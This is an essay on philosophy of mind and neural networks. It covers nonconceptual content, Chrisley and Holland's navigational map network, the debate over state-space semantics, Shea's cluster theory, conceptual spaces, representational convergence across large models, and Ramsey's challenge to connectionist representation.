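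Content can also be both subconceptual and nonconceptual. In David Marr's theory of vision, early stages of processing represent "zero-crossings", which mark sharp changes in brightness. These states lie well below the level of conscious concepts, and hardly anyone who can see has the concept of a zero-crossing. Many philosophers therefore attribute nonconceptual content to them. McDowell held that such states, which belong to a part of the perceiver and not to the person, only behave as if they had content. If he is right, the same presumably applies to the hidden units of an artificial network.

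Whether the content of a network's states counts as nonconceptual depends largely on what it takes to have a concept. The least demanding view requires only the ability to tell things of one kind from everything else, so a network that reliably sorts horses from other animals would have the concept of a horse. The most demanding view requires the ability to justify and defend the judgement that something is a horse. The sorting network cannot do that, so any content its states have would be nonconceptual.

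## A network that learns a map, 1990–1995

Cussins looked to neural networks for the mechanisms behind his theory of how concepts develop, and Ron Chrisley tried to build some of them. Chrisley wrote his first paper on the resulting network, the Connectionist Navigational Map, for a 1990 summer school in San Diego, where Smolensky was on the faculty and Chalmers was a fellow student. The paper appeared with the others from the school in *Connectionist Models* (Touretzky, Elman and colleagues, 1991).

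Chrisley and Holland (1994) named this approach "synthetic epistemology" in *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology*. It means building and analysing simple artificial systems to clarify philosophical questions about how agents represent the world. They compared it to learning aerodynamics from a simple glider rather than from a sparrow's feathers and muscles. The network was not meant as a model of how any animal learns.

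Chrisley and Holland wanted to clarify what it is to represent the world before conceiving of it as independent of oneself. A representation is objective, in their sense, if it presents a thing as something that could exist while nobody perceives it. Representations can be more or less objective, and they followed Cussins in taking learning to navigate as a model case of an increase in objectivity.

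### Two mappings and a remembered route

The network's task is to predict what a simulated robot would sense if it made a certain move. The current sensation and the move are not enough for this prediction, because two places can produce the same sensation but have different surroundings. The network therefore needs its own record of where the robot is, called the location code, which is an activation vector over five units.

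Two smaller networks share the work. The first, T, takes a location code and a move and produces a new location code. The second, D, takes a location code and produces the sensations predicted for that place. If a is the code for the starting place, the prediction for a move north followed by a move east is:

predicted sensation = D(T(T(a, north), east))

The robot's world was a grid of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had a four-bit sensation, such as 1001, so there were only 16 possible sensations for 81 cells. The robot always faced north and could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. T had nine input units, five for the location code and one for each of the four compass directions. A diagonal move activated two of the direction units. T also had six hidden units and five output units. D connected the five location-code units directly to four output units. The whole system had 104 connections.

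The robot first made a journey that began and ended at a cell called home, storing each move and the sensation that followed. The network then learned from the stored record, without any further movement:

1. The program gave home an arbitrary code.
2. T combined this code with the first move to produce a second code, combined the second code with the next move, and so on to the end of the route.
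3. Each step provided one training example. The input was a code and a move, and the target was the sensation that the robot had recorded after that move.
4. Backpropagation adjusted the weights of T and D over six passes through the examples.
5. T now produced different codes, because its weights had changed. The program therefore generated a new set of examples and repeated the process until the network could predict the sensations along the whole route.

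The network received no information about which codes to use or when the route had returned to an earlier cell. It also did not receive the current sensation as input, so it could track the robot's position only through its own codes.

David Rumelhart objected that people and animals mostly find their way by looking at where they are, and that two places in the real world rarely look exactly alike. Chrisley and Holland replied with a story about a conference in Skövde, Sweden. While a speaker is out of the lecture theatre, the others redecorate it to look like one he knows in Brighton. He will be puzzled when he comes back, but he won't think that he has crossed the North Sea. If people relied on small details, such as the age of the paint, to tell the two theatres apart, they would also fail to recognise a room after somebody had moved the projector. Chrisley and Holland concluded that people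 must also represent how places are related to one another. They made the sensations in the grid coarse so that the network would have to do this too.

### Convergence and Holland's objection

The network normally produced a different code each time the route returned to a cell, but Chrisley reported in 1993 that the codes for a cell where the route crossed itself often came to work in the same way. He regarded this as a step towards objectivity because it allowed the network to generalise beyond the moves and sensations in its training. For example, the robot might leave a cell to the north on its first visit and to the east on its second. The network learns to predict what lies north from the first code and what lies east from the second. If the two codes work alike, it can also use the first code to predict what lies east, even though the robot went north on that visit.

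Andy Holland, a master's student at the University of Sussex, checked this result in 1994. He reproduced the convergence very reliably, but found that codes also converged for different cells that merely had the same sensation. This happens because training tends to make two codes similar if D has to turn them into the same four bits. In a symbolic program, by contrast, a programmer can attach the same description to two symbols without making the symbols more alike.

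The convergence that Chrisley had observed might have shown only that the network sorted cells by their sensations, since a cell always produces the same sensation. Chrisley accepted this objection, and he and Holland designed an experiment to find out when the network would do better.

### Systematic coding

They began by defining the achievement they were looking for. The network codes a place systematically if it has a code that meets two conditions:

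- Whenever the network uses this code, or one that works very similarly, it does so for this place and no other.
- Whenever the network needs to represent this place, it can use this code or one that works very similarly.

Holland's cases violate the first condition, and a network that uses an unrelated code on every visit violates the second. Both conditions are matters of degree. Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity concerns which thoughts a thinker can have, and Chrisley and Holland said they were unsure how their own technical notion related to it.

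The definition depends on what it is for two codes to work similarly. Chrisley's 1993 paper had relied too much on the distance between codes, meaning the ordinary geometric distance between two lists of numbers. The new paper replaced it with functional equivalence, which compares the predictions that the codes lead to:

F = −(d₀ + d₁) / 2

Here d₀ is the distance between the sensations the two codes predict for the current cell, and d₁ is the average distance between their predictions after each of the eight possible moves. F is 0 when the two codes lead to identical predictions, and it becomes more negative as the predictions differ more.

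Chrisley and Holland also used two simpler measures. One is the percentage of the eight moves after which the predicted four-bit patterns match, and the other is the percentage of the 32 predicted bits that match. If two codes always disagree about the first bit and agree about the other three, they match on 75% of bits but 0% of patterns. None of these measures depends on whether the predictions are right, so two codes that lead to the same mistakes still match.

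### Closer together but less alike

Three of the learned codes showed that distance and function do not always match. The codes are numbered by the move that produced them, and the counts in the table follow from the percentages Chrisley and Holland gave.

| Codes compared | Distance between them | Matching bits | Matching patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 and 24 | 0.87 | 28 of 32 | 5 of 8 |
| 29 and 33 | 0.74 | 27 of 32 | 4 of 8 |

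Code 29 was closer to code 33 but worked more like code 24, and the measure F gave the same order. Chrisley and Holland attributed the mismatch to the network's non-linearity, which means that the size of a difference between codes need not match the size of its effects.

Unequal weights can be enough to make distant codes produce the same output and nearby codes produce different ones. In a made-up case, an output unit receives input from two units through weights of 10 and 0, with a bias of −5. The codes (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.9) are 0.8 apart, but both give a total of 0 and an output of 0.5. The codes (0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1) are 0.2 apart, but give outputs of about 0.27 and 0.73, which round to 0 and 1. Geometric distance counts differences on every unit equally, but the rest of the network may ignore some differences and amplify others.

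In the real example, the two pairs differ by only a single bit and a single pattern. It is also unclear which route the codes came from. Chrisley and Holland assigned them to a route that has only 29 moves as printed, so it cannot have produced code 33. The numbers fit another of their routes, where codes 29 and 24 belonged to different cells with the same sensation and code 33 belonged to a third cell with a different sensation. If the codes came from that route, the two that worked more alike were another instance of Holland's problem.

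Even so, the example shows that one cannot safely infer that a network uses two codes in the same way just because they are close together. Reading content off clusters of activation vectors, as some philosophers have proposed, requires a further reason to think that the clusters affect what the network does.

### Seven routes through the grid

Chrisley and Holland hypothesized that the network would code a place systematically only if the structure of its route made this useful for reducing prediction errors. To test this, they chose two cells, A and B, that produced the same sensation, 1001, but had different surroundings. For example, the robot sensed 0100 north of A and 1111 north of B. They wrote seven routes, from 29 to 37 moves long, each visiting both cells four times. The routes differed in how many ways they led into and out of the two cells.

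They expected the best coding from routes with one way into each cell and several ways out. Arriving by the same move each time gives T similar inputs, which should make the codes for a cell similar. Leaving in several directions means the network must predict several neighbouring sensations, which should make the codes for A and B more different because the two cells have different neighbours. On one of these routes, the robot always entered A by moving east and B by moving north, and it left each cell once in each of the four compass directions.

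They expected the worst coding when cells had several ways in and only one way out, especially if the way out of A differed from the way out of B. The network could then use the same code for both cells, because that code could lead to one prediction with a move north and to the other with a move east.

The score for each route was the average functional equivalence of codes for the same cell minus the average for codes for different cells. With four visits each to cells A and B, there are six pairs of codes for A, six for B, and 16 that pair a code for A with one for B. If pairs for the same cell matched on 90% of patterns and pairs for different cells on 40%, the score would be 50%. A network that used one code everywhere would score 0 because both averages would be 100%, so convergence alone can't produce a high score.

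| Ways into each cell | Ways out of each cell | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, the same for A and B | Several | 2 | 1 |
| One, different for A and B | Several | 1 | 2 |
| Several | Several | 3 | 5 |
| One, different for A and B | One, different for A and B | 4 | 4 |
| One, the same for A and B | One, the same for A and B | 5 | 3 |
| Several | One, the same for A and B | 6 | 6 or 7 |
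| Several | One, different for A and B | 7 | 6 or 7 |

The main prediction held on all three measures of functional equivalence. Routes with one way in and several ways out produced the most systematic codes, followed by routes with one of each, then routes with several ways in and one way out. This last group had negative scores, meaning that codes for different cells worked more alike than codes for the same cell.

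Two other predictions failed. Chrisley and Holland had expected the codes for A and B to be easier to separate if the robot entered the two cells by different moves, but the opposite was true. They had also expected the route with several ways in and several ways out to do fairly well, but it beat only the two worst routes. They inferred that making the codes for one cell similar to each other matters more to the score than separating the codes for different cells.

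They reported that the network generalised perfectly after training on the best routes. On these routes, each of the four codes for A had occurred with a different direction out of A, but the codes were so similar in function that any of them led to correct predictions for all four directions. The network could therefore predict the result of going south from A at a point in the route where the robot had always gone east. This recombination of a place with a move faintly resembles what Evans's generality constraint requires of thoughts.

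The evidence is thin, because Chrisley and Holland ran only one route of each type. The routes differed in length and in which other cells they passed through, and either difference could have affected the order. Chrisley and Holland say that coding becomes more systematic as more ways of reaching a place lead to equivalent codes. But the best routes always entered A from the same side, so they could not show that the network recognised A from other directions. The route with several ways in and out, which is closest to free exploration, tested this and produced poor codes. By the standard of Cussins's perspective-dependence ratio, this poor result is more important than the good ones.

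The researchers designed one of the best routes to encourage systematic codes only for A and B. But when they used a cluster analysis to group the network's codes by distance, the codes for the other cells unexpectedly seemed well ordered too. They suggested that systematic codes for a few places might help the network to develop them everywhere. Their diagram shows an exception at home, where the codes for arrivals from the north and north-west form one group and those for arrivals from the south and east form another. Their own argument about distance is also a reason to treat the diagram with caution.

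Axel Cleeremans had meanwhile studied networks that learned to predict the next letter in strings generated by a simple grammar. He found that a network with too many hidden units tended to use different patterns for the same point in the grammar, which prevented it from generalising. This condition was inside the network, whereas Chrisley and Holland looked for conditions in the robot's surroundings and actions. Cleeremans had trained his network on 60,000 strings, too many for him to tell which mattered. This was easier to tell with Chrisley and Holland's route of about 30 moves.

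### What the codes are about

Systematic coding is a useful test, but it does not give the codes their content. Chrisley and Holland took a code to represent A if the network used it at the point in the record where the robot had reached A. They could do this because they had a plan of the grid, which the network lacked.

On the routes with the lowest scores, the network used similar codes at A and B. One could say that it mistook B for A, or that its code meant "a cell with the sensation 1001" and was correct at both. This is the same disjunction problem that arises with flies and pellets. The score is low on either interpretation, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

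The best codes are harder to interpret as standing only for a sensation, because they distinguish two cells that produce the same sensation. They could still stand for a pattern of surroundings rather than a particular place. Functional equivalence depends only on what a code leads to, because Chrisley and Holland deliberately left a code's causes out of the definition. If the grid had contained an exact copy of A and its neighbours in another corner, one code could have led to correct predictions in both. Predicting further ahead would distinguish the two areas only if something beyond them differed.

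Training does at least provide a standard of error for predictions. If the network predicts 0100 north of A and the record contains 1111, the prediction is wrong. A teleosemanticist could add that the codes have the function of helping D and T to predict sensations, since training adjusted the weights for that purpose. A code would then be correct when the robot is where the predictions would come true. But that condition is compatible with the code meaning either "the robot is at A" or "the robot is somewhere with surroundings like A's", just as selection in the frog's case was compatible with both flies and small, dark, moving things.

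The content may not even be spatial. Chrisley and Holland noted that their work could be seen as extending research on how networks learn finite state machines, abstract systems that move between states according to fixed rules. They believed that adding sensations, which different states can share, began to justify talk of space. If that was a mistake, they said, the work would still be useful as a study of finite state machines. Nothing in the training identifies "north" as a direction. A network trained on an abstract machine with the same states and transitions could end up with the same weights, which is the same problem as the one about the animals and the cities.

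A better test would be whether the network has learned how moves combine. Going east, south and then west leads to the same cell as going south. Chrisley and Holland asked whether a robot that had taken only the longer path could predict the result of the shorter one, but left this for later work. A network that passed would have learned something general about moves in a grid. Researchers have since tested whether transformers, the kind of network behind language models, learn maps that are coherent in a related way.

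The argument from systematic coding to objectivity is also incomplete. When the network predicts what the robot would sense to the north, it represents something the robot is not sensing, but it could do this even if it coded a place differently on every visit. Systematic coding also links each place to the same expectations every time. This is part of treating the place as something that stays there, although the network might have only a stable set of expectations. Chrisley and Holland claimed only that objectivity could increase, and doubted that any finite creature could be completely objective.

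They thought rats would be a natural subject for a more realistic version. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, are most active when the rat is at a particular location, much like a systematic location code. Neuroscientists identify these cells in the same way, by comparing their activity with a map that the researchers have but the rat may not.

### Specifying content without sentences

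The content of the location codes is also hard to state. People usually state the content of a belief with a "that"-clause, as in "she believes that the glass is behind her". Such a clause uses the speaker's concepts, so it attributes too much to an infant who cannot think of an unseen glass. In *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994), Chrisley argued that "that"-clauses cannot specify nonconceptual content. He proposed using ideas from robot design instead, because this kind of content belongs to creatures that have bodies and act in real time and space.

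In his Oxford thesis, *Non-conceptual psychological explanation*, Chrisley (1996) applied this to how infants come to understand that hidden objects still exist. He argued that psychologists need to attribute content to the infant to explain the change, but that explanations in terms of thoughts about objects are inadequate. To specify the infant's content successfully, they would have to use computational concepts, and he thought subsymbolic systems were the best vehicles for it. The map network was his main illustration. He took its spatial contents to become more conceptual as its codes became more systematic.

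Chrisley later worked with robots. In *The SEER Project*, Chrisley and Morse described experiments motivated by the need for robots that can keep learning new skills. They thought approaches based on ready-made symbols had held back progress on such robots. In *Synthetic Phenomenology* (2007), Chrisley and Parthemore proposed to specify the content of visual experience by depicting it. A depiction might evoke the content, by producing a similar experience in the viewer, or simply refer to it. They suggested generating the depictions with a robot that perceives and acts, since this would make them easier to produce and combine. The robot, which would not need experiences of its own, would model a hypothetical organism, and the depictions would specify that organism's visual experience.

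A picture from the robot's camera would not automatically do this. Calì (2022), in *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology*, reports Chrisley and Parthemore's own remark that having an image of a thing is not the same as experiencing it. A picture of a mug also contains no words, but an adult who looks at it will still use the concepts involved in seeing a mug. If the picture is supposed to evoke the organism's content, the viewer may add concepts that the organism lacks.

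One could use the same method on the map network. The measure F compares nine predictions, one for the current cell and one for each of its neighbours, which could be drawn as a three-by-three grid. The drawing would show, without using the word "place", what the network predicts from a location code. But whoever draws it has to choose to put the prediction for "north" above the one for the current cell, and that choice already assumes that the code is about space.

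## Meaning as position in an activation space, 1989 to now

The map network's location codes, each made of five numbers, represented places through their relations to one another, and nobody could identify a place from a single code alone. Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, had already developed this idea into a general theory of meaning in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989).

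An activation vector of three numbers is a point in a space with three dimensions, one for each unit. A layer of a hundred units has a space of a hundred dimensions, in which distance is calculated the same way. Training tends to move the points for similar things closer together. On Churchland's view, which philosophers call state-space semantics, a network's state means "dog" because of its position in this space, near the state for "wolf", further from the one for "cow", and much further from the one for "lightbulb".

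*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) summarises some psychological evidence for the view that concepts are points or regions in a space. People largely agree about which things are similar. They recognise a word faster if a related word came just before it, and they treat some members of a category as more typical than others. The view would explain all of these findings.

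### The missing common space

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the theory in their book *Holism* (1992). If a state's meaning depends on its position, two people mean the same by "dog" only if their states have the same position in the same space. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. But one network may have three hidden units and another five, with nothing to indicate which units correspond. Matching the dimensions by saying that one in each network stands for brightness would assume sameness of meaning, which the theory had to explain.

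Fodor and Lepore thought this left Churchland with the same problem of holism that functional role theories face, and with no way to tell whether two people ever meant the same thing. They argued that communication, language learning and psychological explanation would then be impossible.

### Comparing distances instead of positions

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who worked at the same university as Churchland, agreed with Fodor and Lepore that the theory makes meaning depend on relations between states. They denied that nobody can compare these relations across networks. Their method has three steps:

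1. Present the same items to both networks and record the hidden activation vector for each item.
2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of vectors.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

The method never compares a unit in one network with a unit in the other, so the networks can have different numbers of units. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging one of the spaces does not change the result.

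Suppose network A has two hidden units and gives red the vector (0.1, 0.1), orange (0.4, 0.1) and blue (0.1, 0.5). Network B has three hidden units and gives red (0.5, 0.2, 0.6), orange (0.6, 0.4, 0.8) and blue (0.3, 0.6, 0.2). The distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their components. For red and orange in network B, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the distance is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.

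| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | A minus its mean (0.4) | B minus its mean (0.533) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.233 |
| Red and blue | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Orange and blue | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.167 |

To find the correlation, one multiplies the last two columns row by row and adds the products, which gives 0.04. One then divides by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares:

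r = 0.04 / √(0.02 × 0.0867) ≈ 0.96

A correlation of 1 would mean that the distances in one network increase linearly with those in the other, so A and B arrange the three colours in almost the same way. A third network, C, might use A's vector for orange to represent red, its vector for blue to represent orange, and its vector for red to represent blue. The distances for the three pairs would then be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and their correlation with A's distances would be −0.5, even though the two networks contain the same triangle of points.

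### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with measurements of the light it reflected at different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species. The "real" encoding used 12 measurements, scaled to between 0 and 1. The "binary" encoding wrote the same measurements as 96 zeros and ones, and the "gaussian" encoding spread each measurement over five units. The "sequential" encoding gave the network only the sample's three-digit number in the list.

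They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. Networks with the same encoding ended up with very similar arrangements of the colours, with correlations above 0.87. The comparisons between encodings were as follows:

| Encodings compared | Correlation between inputs | Correlation between hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Real and gaussian | Nearly 1 | Above 0.8 |
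| Binary and either real or gaussian | About 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
| Sequential and any other | Close to 0 | Somewhat lower |

The first row is weak evidence because the inputs already had almost the same structure. The last row is more striking, but the list was ordered by colour, so a sample's number contained information about its category.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using only the real and sequential encodings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another when they shared an encoding, but only about 0.2 to 0.3 with their own inputs, so they had not just copied the arrangement of the inputs. The correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3, and Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most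 likely reason. The experiments are therefore a better reply to Fodor and Lepore for networks of different sizes than for networks with different input encodings.

All the networks also learned from the same five colour labels. Training a network to give the same output for every red sample favours grouping the reds together in the hidden layer, whatever the inputs are like. The result shows that training on shared categories can produce similar hidden-layer representations, but not that different minds would arrive at the same categories.

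### Same structure, same subject?

The method requires matching each point in one network with a point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell do this by labelling each point with the sample that produced it, and only these labels distinguished network A from network C. The labels come from the researchers' knowledge of what the network was shown. A network trained on three cities could score 1 against network A if someone paired its points with the colours, which is the same problem as with the animals and the cities. This part of Fodor and Lepore's objection survives, because the method can establish that two networks have the same structure only after something else has established that they have the same subject.

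Churchland accepted something like this in 1998, in an article that drew on Laakso and Cottrell's work. He now held that a point's content depends both on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. The second condition rules out the cities but brings back the disjunction problem.

Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that similarity of meaning could not replace sameness of meaning, even if someone could measure it. Things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which respect that is. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, so a theory on which "dead" means something similar to being dead cannot say when "Nixon is dead" is true. The same problem arises in explaining behaviour. Someone who wants a diamond has a reason to go into a shop if they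 believe it sells diamonds, but not if they believe only that it sells something similar to diamonds.

A correlation of 0.934 is open to this complaint. The 627 samples give 196,251 distances, and a single number does not show where two networks differ. One network could swap its points for two shades while barely changing the correlation. A defender can answer that exact sameness remains possible in principle, and that psychologists can manage with similarity because exact sameness is rare. That answer works only if psychologists can also say which similarities matter for the behaviour they want to explain.

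### Clusters as the vehicles of content

Nicholas Shea tried to recover sameness of content by treating clusters of points in a hidden layer's activation space as the vehicles of content. He proposed this in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), and developed it in a 2007 article. Smolensky had given each unit a meaning, but on Shea's account single units need not have one, and small differences between points in the same cluster don't affect what they represent.

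Shea starts from the fact that a trained network can often classify items that were not in its training data. The new items produce new patterns of activation, so a list of the old patterns and the correct answers cannot explain this success. But the new patterns often fall into clusters that formed during training. If they do so because the new items share a task-relevant property with the old ones, then the network succeeds by tracking that property. Shea concludes that the cluster represents that property.

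To find a cluster's content, one asks which property its training items share that items in other clusters lack. The property must also have a real causal or constitutive connection with what the output units represent. In NETtalk, one cluster contained vowels and another consonants, a distinction that helps in choosing the right phoneme. A point in the vowel cluster has the content that the present item is a vowel. Shea compares this to feature-placing, because no part of the pattern stands for the item or for being a vowel.

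The proposal allows the hidden layer to misrepresent an input, as when a consonant with an unusual spelling produces a point in the vowel cluster. The output will usually be wrong too, although a second error might correct it. Shea also uses an unpublished story about a network that seemed to have learned to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The tank photographs in the first set were all taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the hidden layer had tracked the light instead, and the network failed on new pictures.

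Fodor and Lepore objected that an extra hidden unit must add a dimension of meaning, just as "wet, drinkable and H2O" means more than "wet and drinkable". Shea replies that this assumes each unit has its own meaning. If clusters have the content instead, a network with three hidden units and one with ten can represent exactly the same things. Their clusters can even be arranged differently, because the relations between clusters help to identify the vehicles but are not part of the content. On this view, if two networks have clear clusters and were trained on the same items, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is good evidence that they share content, but a low score is little evidence that they don't.

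Shea gives up much of Churchland's theory to get this result. A state's meaning no longer comes from its position, but depends mostly on the training items and the output units. In these networks the outputs have content because the people who built them decided what they stand for, so Shea's theory explains how internal states can get content from outputs that already have it, but not how a system first acquires content. He suggests that in animals biological functions could replace the designer's decisions. To exclude contents such as "red or blue or green", he relies on a distinction between natural and artificial properties that philosophers would have to supply. He also assumes that a network will treat nearby points alike, which Chrisley and Holland's location codes did not always support.

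### How new representations could arise

NETtalk's hidden layer had no clusters for vowels and consonants until it was trained. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea uses this result against Fodor's argument that basic concepts must be innate because people learn by testing hypotheses. According to Shea, the argument rests on a more general assumption, that any psychological explanation of a new representation must show how it follows rationally from the contents of earlier ones.

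Fodor had made the same assumption when he asked what distributed representations are distributed over. He said that if the answer is neurons, connectionism is only a claim about how brains implement thoughts, and if it is other representations, connectionism is the old and unsuccessful project of building concepts out of simpler ones. Shea answers that they are distributed over units that carry information without representing anything. A unit carries information about a condition if its activity makes that condition more or less probable. Even when the weights are random, a unit carries information about countless conditions. Training uses these correlations to change the weights until clusters form.

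NETtalk's input units represented letters from the beginning, but they were only causes in the process that produced the vowel cluster. The network did not infer the category of vowels from them or define a vowel as a certain set of letter strings. Shea finds the same pattern in infants, who within half an hour of birth prefer to look at moving shapes with roughly the layout of a face. On Shea's account, this bias supplies examples to a second system, which learns from them to recognise a particular person, John, without needing an earlier thought about him.

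A blow to the head might also cause a new representation without any reasoning, but that would not count as learning. Shea distinguishes the two cases by pointing out that the infant extracts information from its surroundings. Fodor later accepted that people can acquire concepts without testing hypotheses, but he still held that innate constraints determine which concepts the process leads to. NETtalk does not refute this later view, since its designers chose the architecture, the learning rule and the phonemes it had to produce, but it is a counterexample to the stronger claim that a new representation must be either innate or built from old ones.

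Clusters are less help in explaining concepts as Evans understood them. Someone who has the concept of a vowel can combine it with other concepts, whereas a cluster represents only that the present item is a vowel. Shea says in his thesis that his theory does not extend to conceptual representation. In Cussins's terms, a cluster accounts for feature-placing but not for the step to thoughts about objects.

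### Conceptual spaces

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors described three levels of representation. The lowest is a network of units, the highest consists of sentence-like symbols, and between them is a geometric space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness, size or temperature. An object is a point in this space. A natural property is a convex region, which means that any point between two points in the region also belongs to it. For example, if two shades are red, every shade between them is also red.

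This gives a simple account of typical examples, since a property can have a central point and include everything closer to that point than to the centre of any rival property. It also avoids the difficulty about common dimensions, because Gärdenfors starts with dimensions that already have a meaning. Hue and brightness are the same for everyone who can see them, and psychologists can reconstruct such dimensions from people's judgements of similarity, whereas a hidden unit has no such interpretation. Because the theory takes the meaning of its dimensions as given, it describes how concepts are organised but doesn't explain what makes one of the dimensions represent temperature.

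### Convergence between large models

Neuroscientists faced a practical version of Fodor and Lepore's problem, because no unit in a computer model corresponds to a particular cell or point in a brain scan. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) dealt with it much as Laakso and Cottrell had, by comparing the pattern of differences within each system. Many rival measures have followed, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* reports that machine-learning researchers have mostly settled on one called centred kernel alignment.

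In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in the vision model and counted how many of those neighbours' captions were also closest to the picture's own caption in the language model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. They suggested that this was because pictures and texts are both products of the same world, like the shadows in Plato's cave. The highest overlap was only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement, and they left open whether the gap was mostly noise.

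Work since then has both strengthened and weakened the case. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one text model into the space of another without any matching pairs of texts. They could align the two spaces using structure alone, so the labels that Laakso and Cottrell needed are sometimes unnecessary. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić reported that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. When they corrected for this, most of the convergence disappeared on measures of overall structure. Items still had some of the same neighbours in image and text models, but the distances between items did not match.

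Some researchers also doubt what any such score can show. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing pairs of differences misses the overall shape of a space. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how researchers can draw the wrong conclusions about mechanism from similar structure. The story about the tanks suggests one way this could happen. On the first set of photographs, a network that detected tanks and one that detected morning light would have sorted them identically, and their hidden layers might have had nearly the same structure. Only pictures of tanks in the afternoon would have shown that the networks detected different things.

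The same doubt applies to Huh and colleagues' explanation. Pictures and captions come from the same world, but people chose what to photograph and how to describe it. Two models could converge because they both reflect how things are or what people find worth recording. Jha and colleagues' translation doesn't show which explanation is right, because it matches one model's vectors with another's, not with anything outside the models.

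## What makes an internal state a representation, 2004 to now

The philosopher William Ramsey thought that hidden layers usually don't represent anything, whereas Churchland, Shea and others who looked for meaning in activation space had assumed that they do and tried to determine what. *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered* (Ramsey, 2007), compared representations to the solid spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the spheres explained how the stars kept their positions while circling the Earth. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, so nothing needed to carry the stars round, but he kept the spheres. Ramsey argued that cognitive scientists had likewise carried representations over from symbolic theories, where they explained something, to neural networks, where they mostly did not.

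### The job-description challenge

Ramsey thought that anyone who claims that a state is a representation should have to say what it does in the system that makes it one. He called this the job-description challenge. Similarly, a biologist who claims that an organ contains a pump has to explain how it pumps, and saying that it absorbs a chemical would describe a sponge instead. To meet Ramsey's challenge, a theorist has to show that the state's content is relevant to how the system uses it.

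A theory of content does not by itself explain what makes an internal state a representation. A compass needle indicates north because its position depends on magnetic north. But someone could know this without knowing that people use compasses to find their way, and this use is what makes the needle a representation.

Nobody inside a head or a network reads its states the way a person reads a gauge's needle. A theorist who adds an inner reader must also explain that reader's mind, but an account without one may fit things that represent nothing. Allen Newell, for example, had proposed that X designates Y if a process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey pointed out that digestion takes in a beer and then proceeds differently depending on what the drinker has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer would designate the earlier meal.

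### Firing pins and maps

Many scientists call a state a representation because something reliably causes it, as an edge causes activity in certain cells of the visual system. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argued that this is not enough. *Representation Re-construed* notes that, by this standard, rusting iron would represent water and oxygen. In 1988 Fred Dretske had added the condition that the system must have acquired the state because of what the state responds to. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, sets out Ramsey's counterexample to this condition, the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement depends on the trigger, and gunsmiths include a pin for that reason, but the pin just passes on an effect and nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

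Ramsey did accept models as representations. A walker can find out what is behind a hill by looking at a map instead of going there. A computer program can do something similar, without a reader, by operating on symbols arranged like the terrain. Its success would be a mystery unless the symbols stood for parts of the terrain. He also accepted the intermediate steps of a classical computation. A program that multiplies by repeated addition must contain states that stand for the numbers it adds.

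Ramsey thought that hidden units in connectionist networks were usually more like firing pins. A unit responds to some condition and affects the units after it, and calling it a representation adds nothing to that explanation. In *Tacit representation and its problems* he also rejected the idea that a network's weights represent what it knows. Weights dispose a network to behave in certain ways, but so do many physical structures that represent nothing. He thought that supporters of connectionist theories had misdescribed them, not that the theories were false. If the theories succeeded, he thought, psychologists would have returned to something like behaviourism without noticing.

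### Replies on behalf of networks

*Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) describes several replies, including Garzón and Rodriguez's 2009 argument that trained networks do contain models, because the distances between clusters in a hidden layer reflect similarities among the things the network classifies. One could object that these distances exist only as tendencies to produce certain patterns. Morgan answers that Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like a tide but is still a model of one because it works in the same way in certain respects.

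The reply about clusters still needs evidence that the rest of the network responds to the distances, and Chrisley and Holland found that it does not always do so. Their own map network is a better counterexample to Ramsey. It could work through a series of moves and predict the resulting sensations while the robot stood still, so it used its location codes in place of the grid. Morgan also cites Oron Shagrir's example of a network that tracks eye position. Its stable states lie along a line, and each point on the line corresponds to an eye position. Ramsey accepted that some networks contain models but thought they were exceptions, whereas Morgan considers networks like Shagrir's central to current neuroscience.

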